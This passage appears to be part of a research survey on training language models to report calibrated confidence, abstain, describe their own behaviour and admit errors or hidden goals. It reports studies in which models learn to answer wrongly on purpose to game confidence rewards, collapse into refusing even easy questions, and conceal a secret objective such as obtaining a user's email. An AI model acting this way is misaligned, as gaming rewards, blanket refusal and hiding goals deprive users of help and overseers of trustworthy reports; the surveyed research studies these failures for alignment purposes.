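For squared error with weight w, the gap at c = 0 is 1 − w, so any weight up to 1 is safe. For the logarithmic score with weight k, the gap is 1 + k ln(c/(1 − c)), which becomes negative at low enough confidence however small k is. The theorem of Damani and colleagues therefore covers only bounded scoring rules. A developer can still use the logarithmic score by giving it a small weight and setting a minimum confidence. With k = 1/ln 202, for example, a minimum of 1/203 is enough.

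Weighting correctness and the confidence score equally removes the reward for deliberate error, but it rewards a model little for improving on questions it nearly always gets wrong. If the model has probability p of answering correctly, an honest attempt earns p² on average. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 therefore adds only 0.01, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence is still a fixed point at equal weights. They recommend giving correctness more weight than the confidence score. If correctness has double weight, an honest attempt earns p + p², and raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.11.

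### Training with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with too little evidence. After reasoning and answering, the model analyzed its uncertainty in writing and then stated its confidence as a number. The table compares its results with those of a model rewarded only for correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by stated confidence.

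| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other tests: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-only model scored the same as if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the model trained with the combined reward to skip the analysis, its error rose only to 0.09, while adding an analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its error only to 0.34.

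The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of questions, where the average error was still 0.21. The model also sometimes gave several incompatible answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 1. In mathematics, the combined reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but the AUROC of the model's stated confidence was only 0.67. A separate classifier, trained to judge solutions from the model rewarded only for correctness, reached 0.78. The solutions therefore probably contained signs of error that the model's stated confidence didn't reflect.

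Damani and colleagues suggest that having the confidence target change during training may have helped. The model has to keep revising its confidence as its accuracy improves, which might teach it something more general than a fixed set of labels would. They didn't test this explanation separately.

### Models that learned to be wrong

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards to see whether it would give wrong answers on purpose. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, broken down by difficulty, and on the hardest problems from two mathematics datasets.

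| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 41.9 |
| Correctness and squared error, equal weight | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| Correctness and squared error, w = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
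| Squared error alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The HotpotQA results fit the theory well. Doubling the weight of the squared error cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The logarithmic score reduced accuracy even more, as expected from its higher threshold. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, a useless answer whose stated confidence is perfectly accurate.

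The theory is less successful at predicting how much accuracy a model will give up. On DeepMath, both rewards that favour deliberate error on hard questions reduced accuracy to zero even on the easy problems, about half of which the model could learn to solve. On BigMath, doubling the weight did almost no harm. This may be because an average of 32% can come mostly from problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves, so giving up on the uncertain ones loses little accuracy. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model will exploit such a reward.

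A reward that in theory never favors deliberate errors can still lower accuracy. One tested reward gives c, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so answering wrongly on purpose never raises the expected reward. It cut accuracy on the hard DeepMath problems from 41.9% to 29.2%, possibly because it offers little for an honest attempt at a hard problem. When the chance of being right is 0.4, the expected reward for an honest attempt is about 0.09, compared with 0.16 under the equal-weight reward and 0.4 under a reward for correctness alone.

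Another way to prevent deliberate error is to separate the updates. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, found that adding the logarithmic score to a single combined reward often led a model to refuse to answer and state a very low confidence. They then used the correctness reward to update only the solution tokens, and the confidence score to update only the tokens of the analysis and stated confidence, so a wrong solution was not rewarded for being easy to predict. With this change, Qwen2.5-7B reached 76.7% on MATH-500 with a calibration error of 0.03, though it needed 1,024 updates. With the squared error, it reached 75.1% after 512.

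This separation is like holding an outcome fixed while training a forecast of it. It removes the direct incentive, but it is incomplete because the solution and the confidence share parameters.

### Why a model keeps using the same few numbers

A reward can favour truthful confidence without teaching a model to use the whole scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three models before any confidence training. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of the answers, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

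Reinforcement learning can reward a model only for confidence levels that it actually states, so the model is slow to learn a level that it rarely produces. The average push towards a level is the probability that the model states it, times the amount by which its expected reward exceeds the model's average reward. Suppose the model says 0.95 in 99% of its samples and 0.4 in the other 1%, and the true chance of being right is 0.4. With a squared-error penalty, the push towards 0.4 is about 0.003. If the model instead said 0.4 in 20% of its samples and 0.95 in the rest, the push would be about 0.048, or 16 times as strong.

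When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the equal-weight reward, calibration error fell but AUROC didn't rise during training. The model's stated confidence mostly shifted between a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. However, the trained model's final average AUROC across eight mathematics tests was 0.82, up from 0.72 for the original model.

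To broaden the range, they added a stage of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answered each question 50 times, and each answer's confidence label was the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 answers that were right, and 1 if that answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, the right answers got a label of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average label is still 0.6, but the model also learns to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Because 61% of the labels were 0 or 1, the researchers drew equal numbers of examples for each label value. They trained the model to reproduce the reasoning only from right answers.

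With this preparation, the same reinforcement learning gave an AUROC of 0.86 in mathematics and reduced calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086. On eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning, calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.18, but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71.

Other recent methods change what the reward measures. As described in 2026, *RL-ARC* has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rewards for diversity and for coverage at chosen levels of risk. It also keeps the squared-error reward for each answer, but removing that reward had little effect or helped.

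### Labels at both ends of the scale

Fine-tuning on stored labels avoids rewarding deliberate error because the model imitates its examples, but the labels must vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) demonstrates this with Gemma 3 4B, an open model that stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but got 57.2% right. Its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554).

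The model answered 2,000 other trivia questions ten times each. The number of right answers determined each question's confidence label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. These labels therefore require an answer key, although the study describes them as self-consistency. The model got 963 questions right every time and 729 wrong every time, leaving only 308 with mixed results.

Cacioli preregistered a plan to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This filter removed nearly all the low-confidence labels. Most of the remaining 1,107 examples were labelled 95%, and the model learned to say 95% regardless of the question. AUROC fell to 0.509, and under the plan's criteria, the study had to stop.

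In a follow-up outside the plan, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The model almost always stated one of two confidence levels, 5% for 494 of the 1,000 test questions and 95% for 498. It was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was 17 to 18 percentage points too extreme in both groups.

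A control run used the same questions and answers but shuffled the confidence labels. Its AUROC was 0.501, which shows that the improvement came from the match between labels and questions rather than from practice with the format. The result is tentative because it comes from one model and one training run.

Accuracy on the trivia questions also fell, to 49.7%. Wrong answers in the training data are unlikely to be the main cause, because accuracy fell to 49.6% with the filtered data, in which the most common answers were all correct. The labels described the model before training, which answered more of the trivia questions correctly than the trained model did.

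The model's activations also contained more information than its stated confidence. Before training, a probe on a middle layer reached an AUROC of 0.837, higher than the stated confidence reached even after training. Training can therefore narrow this gap, but may not close it.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Abstaining, or declining to answer, is a simpler way to express low confidence. In the basic training method, a developer tests the model on a set of questions, changes the reference answer to "I don't know" for each question it gets wrong, and fine-tunes the model on the full set.

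*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how training a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can't answer also makes it refuse questions it could have answered. Accuracy fell from 45.1% to 28.6% on the trivia test TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. One cause is that questions the model represents in similar ways can get opposite labels. Another is that the labels become outdated as the model learns during training. When the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered well, its probability of the right answer rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below one half. Some of those increases may have been too small to change the answer, but any question the model had learned to answer would still be labelled "I don't know".

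To fix this, they do this brief training first and leave out the questions on which the model improves. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the labels throughout training. The model answers each question several times, and a program checks the answers against the correct one. If any answer is right, the model loses a point for abstaining, just as it does for a wrong answer. If none is right, it gains a point for abstaining.

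Live labels are safer here than in majority voting because they depend on the true answer, so a model can't satisfy them merely by agreeing with itself. But the rule counts a question as known after a single lucky guess. On a four-option test, a model that guesses at random gets at least one of eight attempts right 90% of the time, and the rule would then penalize it for saying it doesn't know.

On Natural Questions, the method reduced Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7% and raised its correct answers from 38.7% to 42.7%. Fine-tuning on stored labels reduced wrong answers to 18.4%, but it also reduced correct answers to 24.8%. The model fine-tuned on stored labels also generalised badly, abstaining on 87.8% of a set of multiple-choice science questions, although the original model had answered 81.7% of them correctly.

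### How refusal takes over

Reinforcement learning can make a model abstain from answering anything. A common reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model responds to the same question eight times, giving six wrong answers and abstaining twice. The average reward is −0.75, and abstaining scores higher than that, so training makes it more likely. Gao and colleagues found that groups of responses containing only errors and abstentions dominated early training. In their runs with the smallest batches, the model soon abstained on every question. All its responses then earned the same reward, so it stopped learning.

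Starting with rewards for correctness alone can cause the opposite failure. The model stopped abstaining entirely, so later rewards for abstaining were never given and had no effect. In the first stage, Gao and colleagues therefore used the correctness reward for half of the data and their own rule for the rest.

Che and colleagues explain why refusal can spread even to easy questions. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and a refusal scores 0. Answering is then worthwhile only if the probability of being correct, p, is above 0.8. If half of the questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.2, answering scores an average of 0.5 on the first half and −3 on the second. The best policy is to answer only the first half. But answering everything averages −1.25 per question, so if the model's tendency to answer depends largely on parameters that all questions share, training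 lowers it everywhere.

Once the model rarely answers, it has little chance to recover. If it answers with probability a, the average update to the log-odds of answering contains the factor a(1 − a), which approaches zero as a does. The update from the usual KL penalty contains the same factor, so it shrinks too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.25 towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart.

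Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering rather than refusing, measured on 500 easy test questions, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although it still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to answer. When the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates but recovered after more than 6,000, so refusal in that run was very long-lasting but not a stable fixed point.

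Changing the penalty for errors may not help once the model rarely answers. Many methods divide rewards by their standard deviation within a group of samples. If only one of G samples contains an answer, its adjusted reward is √(G − 1) when it is right and −√(G − 1) when it is wrong, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. The model then learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above one half.

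### Stating confidence first and abstaining later

A developer can avoid this trap by having the model answer every training question and state its confidence, then withholding low-confidence answers when people use it. The two approaches are closely related. Suppose a user wants an answer only when its chance of being right is above t, and an answer earns 1 − t if right and −t if wrong. A model that states confidence c answers for every threshold below c. Adding up the rewards over those thresholds and doubling the total gives 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the equal-weight reward, y − (c − y)². *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this reward by the same averaging over thresholds.

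Che and colleagues used this approach to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on their mixture of questions, giving correctness twice the weight of the squared error. The share of questions on which the model's confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The model could therefore avoid blanket refusal. However, they read its confidence from its activations with a linear probe instead of asking the model to state it, so the experiment didn't test whether its stated confidence would be equally reliable.

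## Do a model's descriptions of its own behaviour stay true as training changes it?

Besides reporting how sure it is, a model can describe its own behaviour, such as whether a hint changed its answer or which requests it refuses. A developer can check these descriptions without an answer key by running the model and recording what it does. But that record describes the model before training. Training the model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour, because the same parameters produce both.

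Suppose a model answers A when a question comes with the hint "A", and B when it comes without one. The developer stores the correct description of this behaviour, that removing the hint would change the answer to B, as a training label. If the model stops following hints partway through training, it answers B in both cases and the label becomes false. Further training on that label teaches the model to describe how it used to behave.

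Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran into this problem in *Strangers to Themselves* when they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models could get better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but fine-tuning also changed how they behaved, so a tuned model partly described its earlier behaviour.

An earlier experiment gave a more hopeful result. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained GPT-4o to predict simple properties of its responses, such as their second character, without writing the responses out. They then trained it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it responded, but gave it no new examples of predictions. On prompts where its response had changed, its predictions matched the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

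### Introspective coupling

Guo and colleagues studied this effect in more realistic tasks and named it introspective coupling. It occurs when a model is trained on descriptions of its earlier behaviour, but its own descriptions match its current behaviour better. In each task, they removed one part of a prompt (the cue), recorded how the response changed, and trained the model to state the change. The last column of the table covers only test examples where the original labels no longer matched the model's behaviour.

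| Task | Cue | What the model describes | Descriptions matching the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | A suggested answer | Its choice of answer | 79% |
| Moral judgements of Reddit stories | An instruction that presents the story as someone else's post | Its verdict on the person | 82% |
| Harmless and harmful requests | A stated role for the user, such as sex-education teacher | Whether it refuses | 63% |

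The training loss combines the usual loss on the stored descriptions with a KL penalty on the behaviour:

loss = −log p(stored description) + λ × KL(p₀‖p).

Here p₀ is the original model's distribution over responses to the ordinary prompts, and p is the current model's. Guo and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main runs.

Without training, Qwen3-8B described the effect of a cue correctly in only 14% to 18% of cases, even with worked examples in the prompt. After training on the multiple-choice task, its descriptions matched its current behaviour in about 88% of cases and its original behaviour, which had supplied the labels, in 78.5%. Four other models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, showed a similar gap.

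The gap reversed without the penalty. With the penalty, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original answers on about 86% of the training questions. Without the penalty, this fell to about 54%, almost entirely because the model began to respond differently to hints.

This may be because the model learns to produce descriptions with the same computation that produces its answers. If the labels mostly agree with its current behaviour, the model can match most of them by working out what it would answer and reporting that, and this method stays accurate when the behaviour changes. If the labels often disagree with its current behaviour, this method fits them poorly, and the model has to learn the old behaviour as a separate set of facts.

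Guo and colleagues looked for such shared computation using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They paired questions on which the same hint had different effects, and copied activations between them at one layer and word position at a time. In the model trained with the penalty, positions that strongly shifted the answer also tended to shift the model's description, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model.

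### How closely the labels must match

Guo and colleagues hypothesise that coupling requires labels that mostly agree with the model's current behaviour throughout training. To test this, they generated new labels at every training step. A chosen share described the current behaviour correctly, and the rest gave a random wrong description. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were correct. At 60% or less, the model's descriptions fitted neither its current nor its original behaviour well.

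In all these runs, only about half of the behaviour still matched the original model's, similar to the run without the penalty. Coupling could therefore occur even after the model had changed a great deal, as long as the labels were updated to match its current behaviour.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on labels that described Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the penalty kept its behaviour close to the original Qwen's. The correct descriptions for the two models agree on only 53% of examples. Qwen's descriptions nevertheless matched its own behaviour better than they matched the Llama labels. Their accuracy was 69%, compared with 88% when Qwen was trained on its own labels.

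An agreement of 53% is well below the 70% threshold, so the threshold can't hold in general. The experiment that found the threshold used five times the usual learning rate (the size of each training step), because at the usual rate even very noisy labels did little harm.

A separate sweep over learning rates counts against the hypothesis more directly. At higher rates, the model's behaviour moved further from the stored labels, which should have weakened coupling if the hypothesis were right. The model's descriptions did match both its old and its current behaviour less well, but the match with the old behaviour fell faster, so the gap in favour of the current behaviour grew. At the lowest rate there was no gap. Guo and colleagues suggest that large training steps may lead the model to reuse the computation behind its answer when it describes its behaviour, but they haven't tested this.

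How much training can change the network also matters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices, whose size depends on a number called the rank. With ranks up to 80, the model's behaviour drifted less than in full training, so the labels stayed more accurate, but coupling didn't appear. It appeared at rank 96 and grew stronger up to rank 256.

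### Stored and live labels

When a model's behaviour barely changes during training, refreshing the labels may be a waste of effort. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models with LoRA to answer several kinds of question about their own behaviour, mostly using labels from the original model. In tests with supervised fine-tuning, refreshing some of the labels every 30 to 125 steps made training take 25% to 60% longer without improving the results. Refreshing labels didn't help reinforcement learning either.

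Training a model to describe its current behaviour can also work. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, the model also learned to state that probability. For 40 of the other 50, the researchers then rewarded it for stating a probability that predicted the flips it was currently producing.

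The measure of success was R², which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a match no better than always stating the average. On ten coins left out of the reward training, the R² between the model's stated probabilities and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of all the other coins reached 0.62.

### Becoming easier to predict

Pres and colleagues held the behaviour fixed when they scored these statements, and updated only the statements. If training had also updated the flips, the same reward would have favoured predictable coins. An accurate statement about a coin that lands heads 70% of the time gets an average log score of −0.61 per flip, while an accurate statement about a coin that always lands heads gets 0. Training could therefore have raised the score by manipulating the behaviour, without making the statements any more accurate.

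Something similar happens in much simpler networks. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or film reviews while also predicting some of their own activations. The loss was

w_c × (classification loss) + (w_s/n) × (â − a)²,

where a is the list of n activations, â is the network's prediction of them, the square is summed over the list, and w_c and w_s are weights. Both a and â depend on the network's parameters, and the procedure had no stop-gradient, so training could reduce the error by improving the prediction or by changing the activations.

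The networks became simpler, with final-layer weights that clustered more tightly and a lower estimate of the effective number of parameters. Premakumar and colleagues regard this as a benefit because it resembles regularization. Accuracy on handwritten digits usually changed little, but it broke down in the two smallest digit networks when self-prediction was weighted heavily. The researchers suggest that the extra task interfered with learning to classify.

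A suitable baseline can reveal this kind of improvement in a language model. Suppose a model's answer changes under half of all edits to a prompt, and it correctly predicts whether it will change 60% of the time. After training, its answer changes under only 10% of edits, and it always predicts no change. Its accuracy has risen to 90%, but its predictions no longer distinguish one edit from another. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract from the model's accuracy the score of a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. They call the difference skill, and in this example it falls from 0.10 to 0.

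Guo and colleagues checked for the same problem in several ways. The mix of behaviours stayed much the same after training, and the model was accurate both when the hint mattered and when it didn't. They also trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on correct descriptions of the trained model's behaviour. The copy described that behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, exactly matching the first model's accuracy on the original behaviour, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn. As a control, Binder and colleagues chose prompts on which the trained and untrained models' responses had similar entropy, and their results held.

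Even with these controls, a model might describe itself wrongly and then change its behaviour to fit the description. Its descriptions would become accurate without its behaviour becoming any easier for another model to predict.

A further experiment by Guo and colleagues makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. While training Qwen to describe the effects of hints on ordinary questions, they also taught it answers to invented questions about nonsense science, without training it to describe its behaviour on them. Asked how hints affected its answers to these questions, the model correctly described the behaviour this training had produced 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time on similar questions it had never seen. A model without the nonsense training described these behaviours no better than chance.

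The descriptions also kept matching the model's behaviour when more ordinary training data changed it, including real user conversations, unusually warm replies and blunt refusals. A model might therefore report side effects of its training without new labels. But Guo and colleagues trained each model on only one type of cue. The method also fails when a cue almost never changes the behaviour, because the correct description is then nearly always the same.

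A model's descriptions of its own behaviour can become accurate without training on descriptions. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained only on a decision task involving 100 characters. Between two checkpoints, its score on the decisions rose from 0.82 to 0.92, while the faithfulness of its descriptions of those decisions rose from about 0.25 to 0.83.

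Developers can train a model's description of its behaviour to match what it does or, if they want the behaviour to change, train the behaviour to match the description. Pres and colleagues tried both with rules a model had written for how it handles sensitive requests. Training the rules to match the behaviour made them more honest, and another model's success in predicting the model's refusals from them rose from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour to match the rules instead cut the model's failure rate on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%.

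### How accurate self-descriptions are

Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models on nine kinds of question, such as how likely an edit is to change an answer or which part of a prompt affects it most. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of only 0.147, where 0 is no better than the simple rule. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a short misleading statement wouldn't change their answer to a school mathematics problem. It changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. More capable models weren't reliably better at describing their own behaviour in this test, though newer models may do better.

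Reinforcement learning improved skill in three smaller models. Part of the improvement came from following the required answer format, since unreadable answers scored zero. The last column gives the share of the raw score gain that came from better descriptions.

| Model | Skill before | Skill after | Share from better descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | 88% |
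| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | 38% |

The gains carried over to some kinds of questions the models hadn't trained on. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports that training two models to predict the effects of prompt edits improved their predictions about hints, although the training didn't include hints. Neither study treats such improvement as proof that a model can observe its own workings.

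### Can a model describe itself better than another model can?

If a model has special access to its own behaviour, it should predict that behaviour better than another model with the same information. Binder and colleagues tested this by training a second model on the first one's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted properties of its own responses with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same data about Llama's behaviour, reached 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted properties of its own responses with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama reached 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o's. Training on more examples didn't close the gap.

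Later comparisons are mixed, as the table shows.

| Study | What the models predicted | The model itself | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of Llama's short responses | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether hints or pushback would sway Llama | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | The effect of a hint on Qwen | About 88% | 78.5% |
| Zeng and colleagues | How often edits would change Qwen's output (skill) | 0.129 | 0.067 |
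| Blandfort and Pawar | How often various behaviours occur (correlation) | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The comparison by Guo and colleagues is especially strict because the other model was a copy of the same original Qwen. It had much the same knowledge and habits, but it still described the trained model less well. Zeng and colleagues' result depended on which models were compared. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted its own behaviour better than the other's, but Qwen predicted Llama-3.1-8B better than Llama predicted itself.

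The models in the last row had no special training for the comparison. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a right answer under pressure or breaking a company policy. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their measured behaviour. This rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35.

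The models also described themselves too favourably. On harmful behaviours, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. The share of measurable variation specific to individual models ranged from about 4% on a test of capability to about 97% on tests of following policies. Self-prediction was weak even on the policy tests, so the problem was not that all models behave alike.

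A model may predict itself better than other models do simply because it is most similar to itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finds that models learn to explain their own internal features better than other models do. It also finds that a model explains another's features better the more similar the two are. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related interpretation of Binder and colleagues' results, which is that a model's access to its own learned concepts helps it predict itself, but that this doesn't show it is aware of how it processes information.

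Explanations that a model writes after answering give somewhat stronger results. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its answers help others predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families do. Some of this advantage may come from the model having seen its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing before they answer.

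### Accurate descriptions without a self-model

Even a consistently accurate description need not come from the state it describes. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), Konrad argues that for any mechanism that reads a model's internal state and reports it, another could produce the same reports with the same probabilities from the prompt alone. An experimenter can't tell the two apart just by comparing prompts with reports, and would have to change the internal state while keeping the prompt the same.

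Konrad also tested how easily a prompt can distort such reports. He changed how three open models answered questions by adding directions for joy, anger, fear or calm to their activations. Then, with no direction added, he showed each model four answers produced under one emotion and asked how it would answer under another. All three models' reports moved towards the wording of the examples. The shift was largest in Llama, at about 14% of the distance between the two emotions' answers. Having the model first state which emotion the examples came from largely removed the shift.

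This experiment is a weak test of introspection because the model giving the report wasn't in the emotional state it had to describe. It could only guess from the prompt, so the examples influenced it. The result shows that a model is easy to mislead about hypothetical states, but not that it ignores a state it is actually in.

Guo and colleagues' patching experiment comes closer to the test that Konrad's argument requires, because it changed activations and left the text alone. But the patches changed activations on the question, which the model reads both when it answers and when it describes its answer, so they could have changed both outputs without the description drawing on the answer. The researchers also compared the descriptions with the answer the model gives when the hint is absent, which a correct description has to state. The effects in this comparison were smaller, and the description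 and the no-hint answer changed together only when the patch came from a question where the hint mattered and went into one where it didn't. Guo and colleagues have no explanation for this asymmetry.

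## Does training a model to admit its errors and lies make it honest?

A developer can also train a model to report what it has just done, such as giving a wrong answer or breaking an instruction. These reports are easier to check than descriptions of what the model would have done without a hint, because the developer has a record of what the model did. They also cover things the model may have a reason to hide. This training makes admissions more common, sometimes in situations very unlike the training examples, but it is less clear that it makes the model more honest in general.

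### Self-report fine-tuning

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. They used 385 school-level factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and built two conversations from each question:

1. The user asks the question, and the assistant gives the right answer in one conversation and the wrong answer in the other.
2. The user asks whether that response was true, and the assistant truthfully says yes or no.

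The model trained on both of the assistant's replies, so it learned to give wrong answers about half the time as well as to admit them.

The researchers then gave the model four much longer tasks, each with a secret objective. In one, it acted as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address. The system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) contained the objective and an order to keep it confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had hidden goals. In control runs, the model had no secret objective.

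The replies were scored by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of admissions that were correct and R is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted. The trained model had an average F1 of 0.98 and made false admissions in at most 1% of control cases. The original model always denied having a hidden objective, so its F1 was 0.

When asked further questions about the objective, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none. Giving the trained model an innocent cover story made little difference on three of the four tasks.

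In these reports, the model admitted having an objective when it had one and denied it when it didn't. But the objective was still in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat what it could read. Li and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to objectives a model acquires in training, which it might be unable to put into words. After learning to admit its hidden objectives, the model still pursued them as successfully as before.

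The trained model may admit its objective more often partly because it has become less obedient, since admitting the objective meant breaking the order to keep it secret. When a system prompt conflicted with a user's request, the original model followed the system prompt 72% of the time and the trained model 61%. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause of the admissions, but they recommend future tests in which honesty doesn't require breaking an instruction.

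### Correcting lies the model would tell

Training a model to be honest changes little where it is already honest. Asked in a follow-up question whether the answer in a short conversation was true, GPT-4.1 was correct 99% of the time. This fell to 72% after researchers trained it only to give wrong answers, without the follow-up question.

If we treat these figures as the probability p of an honest reply, the usual training loss pushes up the log-odds of honesty in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 28 times as strong at 72% (0.28) as at 99% (0.01). Training the model to give wrong answers therefore created much of the dishonesty that training it to admit them could correct.

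Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers kept the wrong answers in the conversations but trained the model only on the admissions. Its ability to report hidden objectives fell sharply on two tasks, and it revealed no details on any of the four. When they added an instruction to give a false answer, which made the errors more like ones the model would produce itself, part of the effect returned.

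The labels also had to match what the model believed. Li and colleagues chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. In one version, the labels followed the answer key. They were factually correct, but they trained the model to call its own belief false and the right answer true, and the improvement on hidden objectives mostly disappeared. Much of it came back in the other version, where the labels followed the model's belief.

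### Confessing to mistakes the model never made

In Li and colleagues' training data, the wrong answers came from outside the model. The label "my previous response was false" is true of these answers and usually matches what the model believes about them. But at the start of training, it is false as a description of the model's own behavior, because the model would not have given those answers. Training the model on both the wrong answers and the admissions makes the label true by teaching the model to give wrong answers of this kind.

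Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the model trained with the original method gave wrong answers to 43% of the factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 answered correctly.

They tried to avoid this by using the model's own mistakes. They built two training sets from the same exam questions, which GPT-4.1 got right between 40% and 80% of the time. What they call off-policy data used wrong answers that the model never gave in ten attempts, while what they call on-policy data used wrong answers that it did give. Li and colleagues use the terms differently, describing their own training as on-policy because the model learns to produce the supplied answers itself.

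The table compares the two. For the second row, the system prompt told the model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. The score is how often the model then admitted that a wrong answer was wrong, minus how often it said a right answer was wrong.

| Measure | Original model | Supplied wrong answers | Its own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on factual questions | 9% | 48% | 11% |
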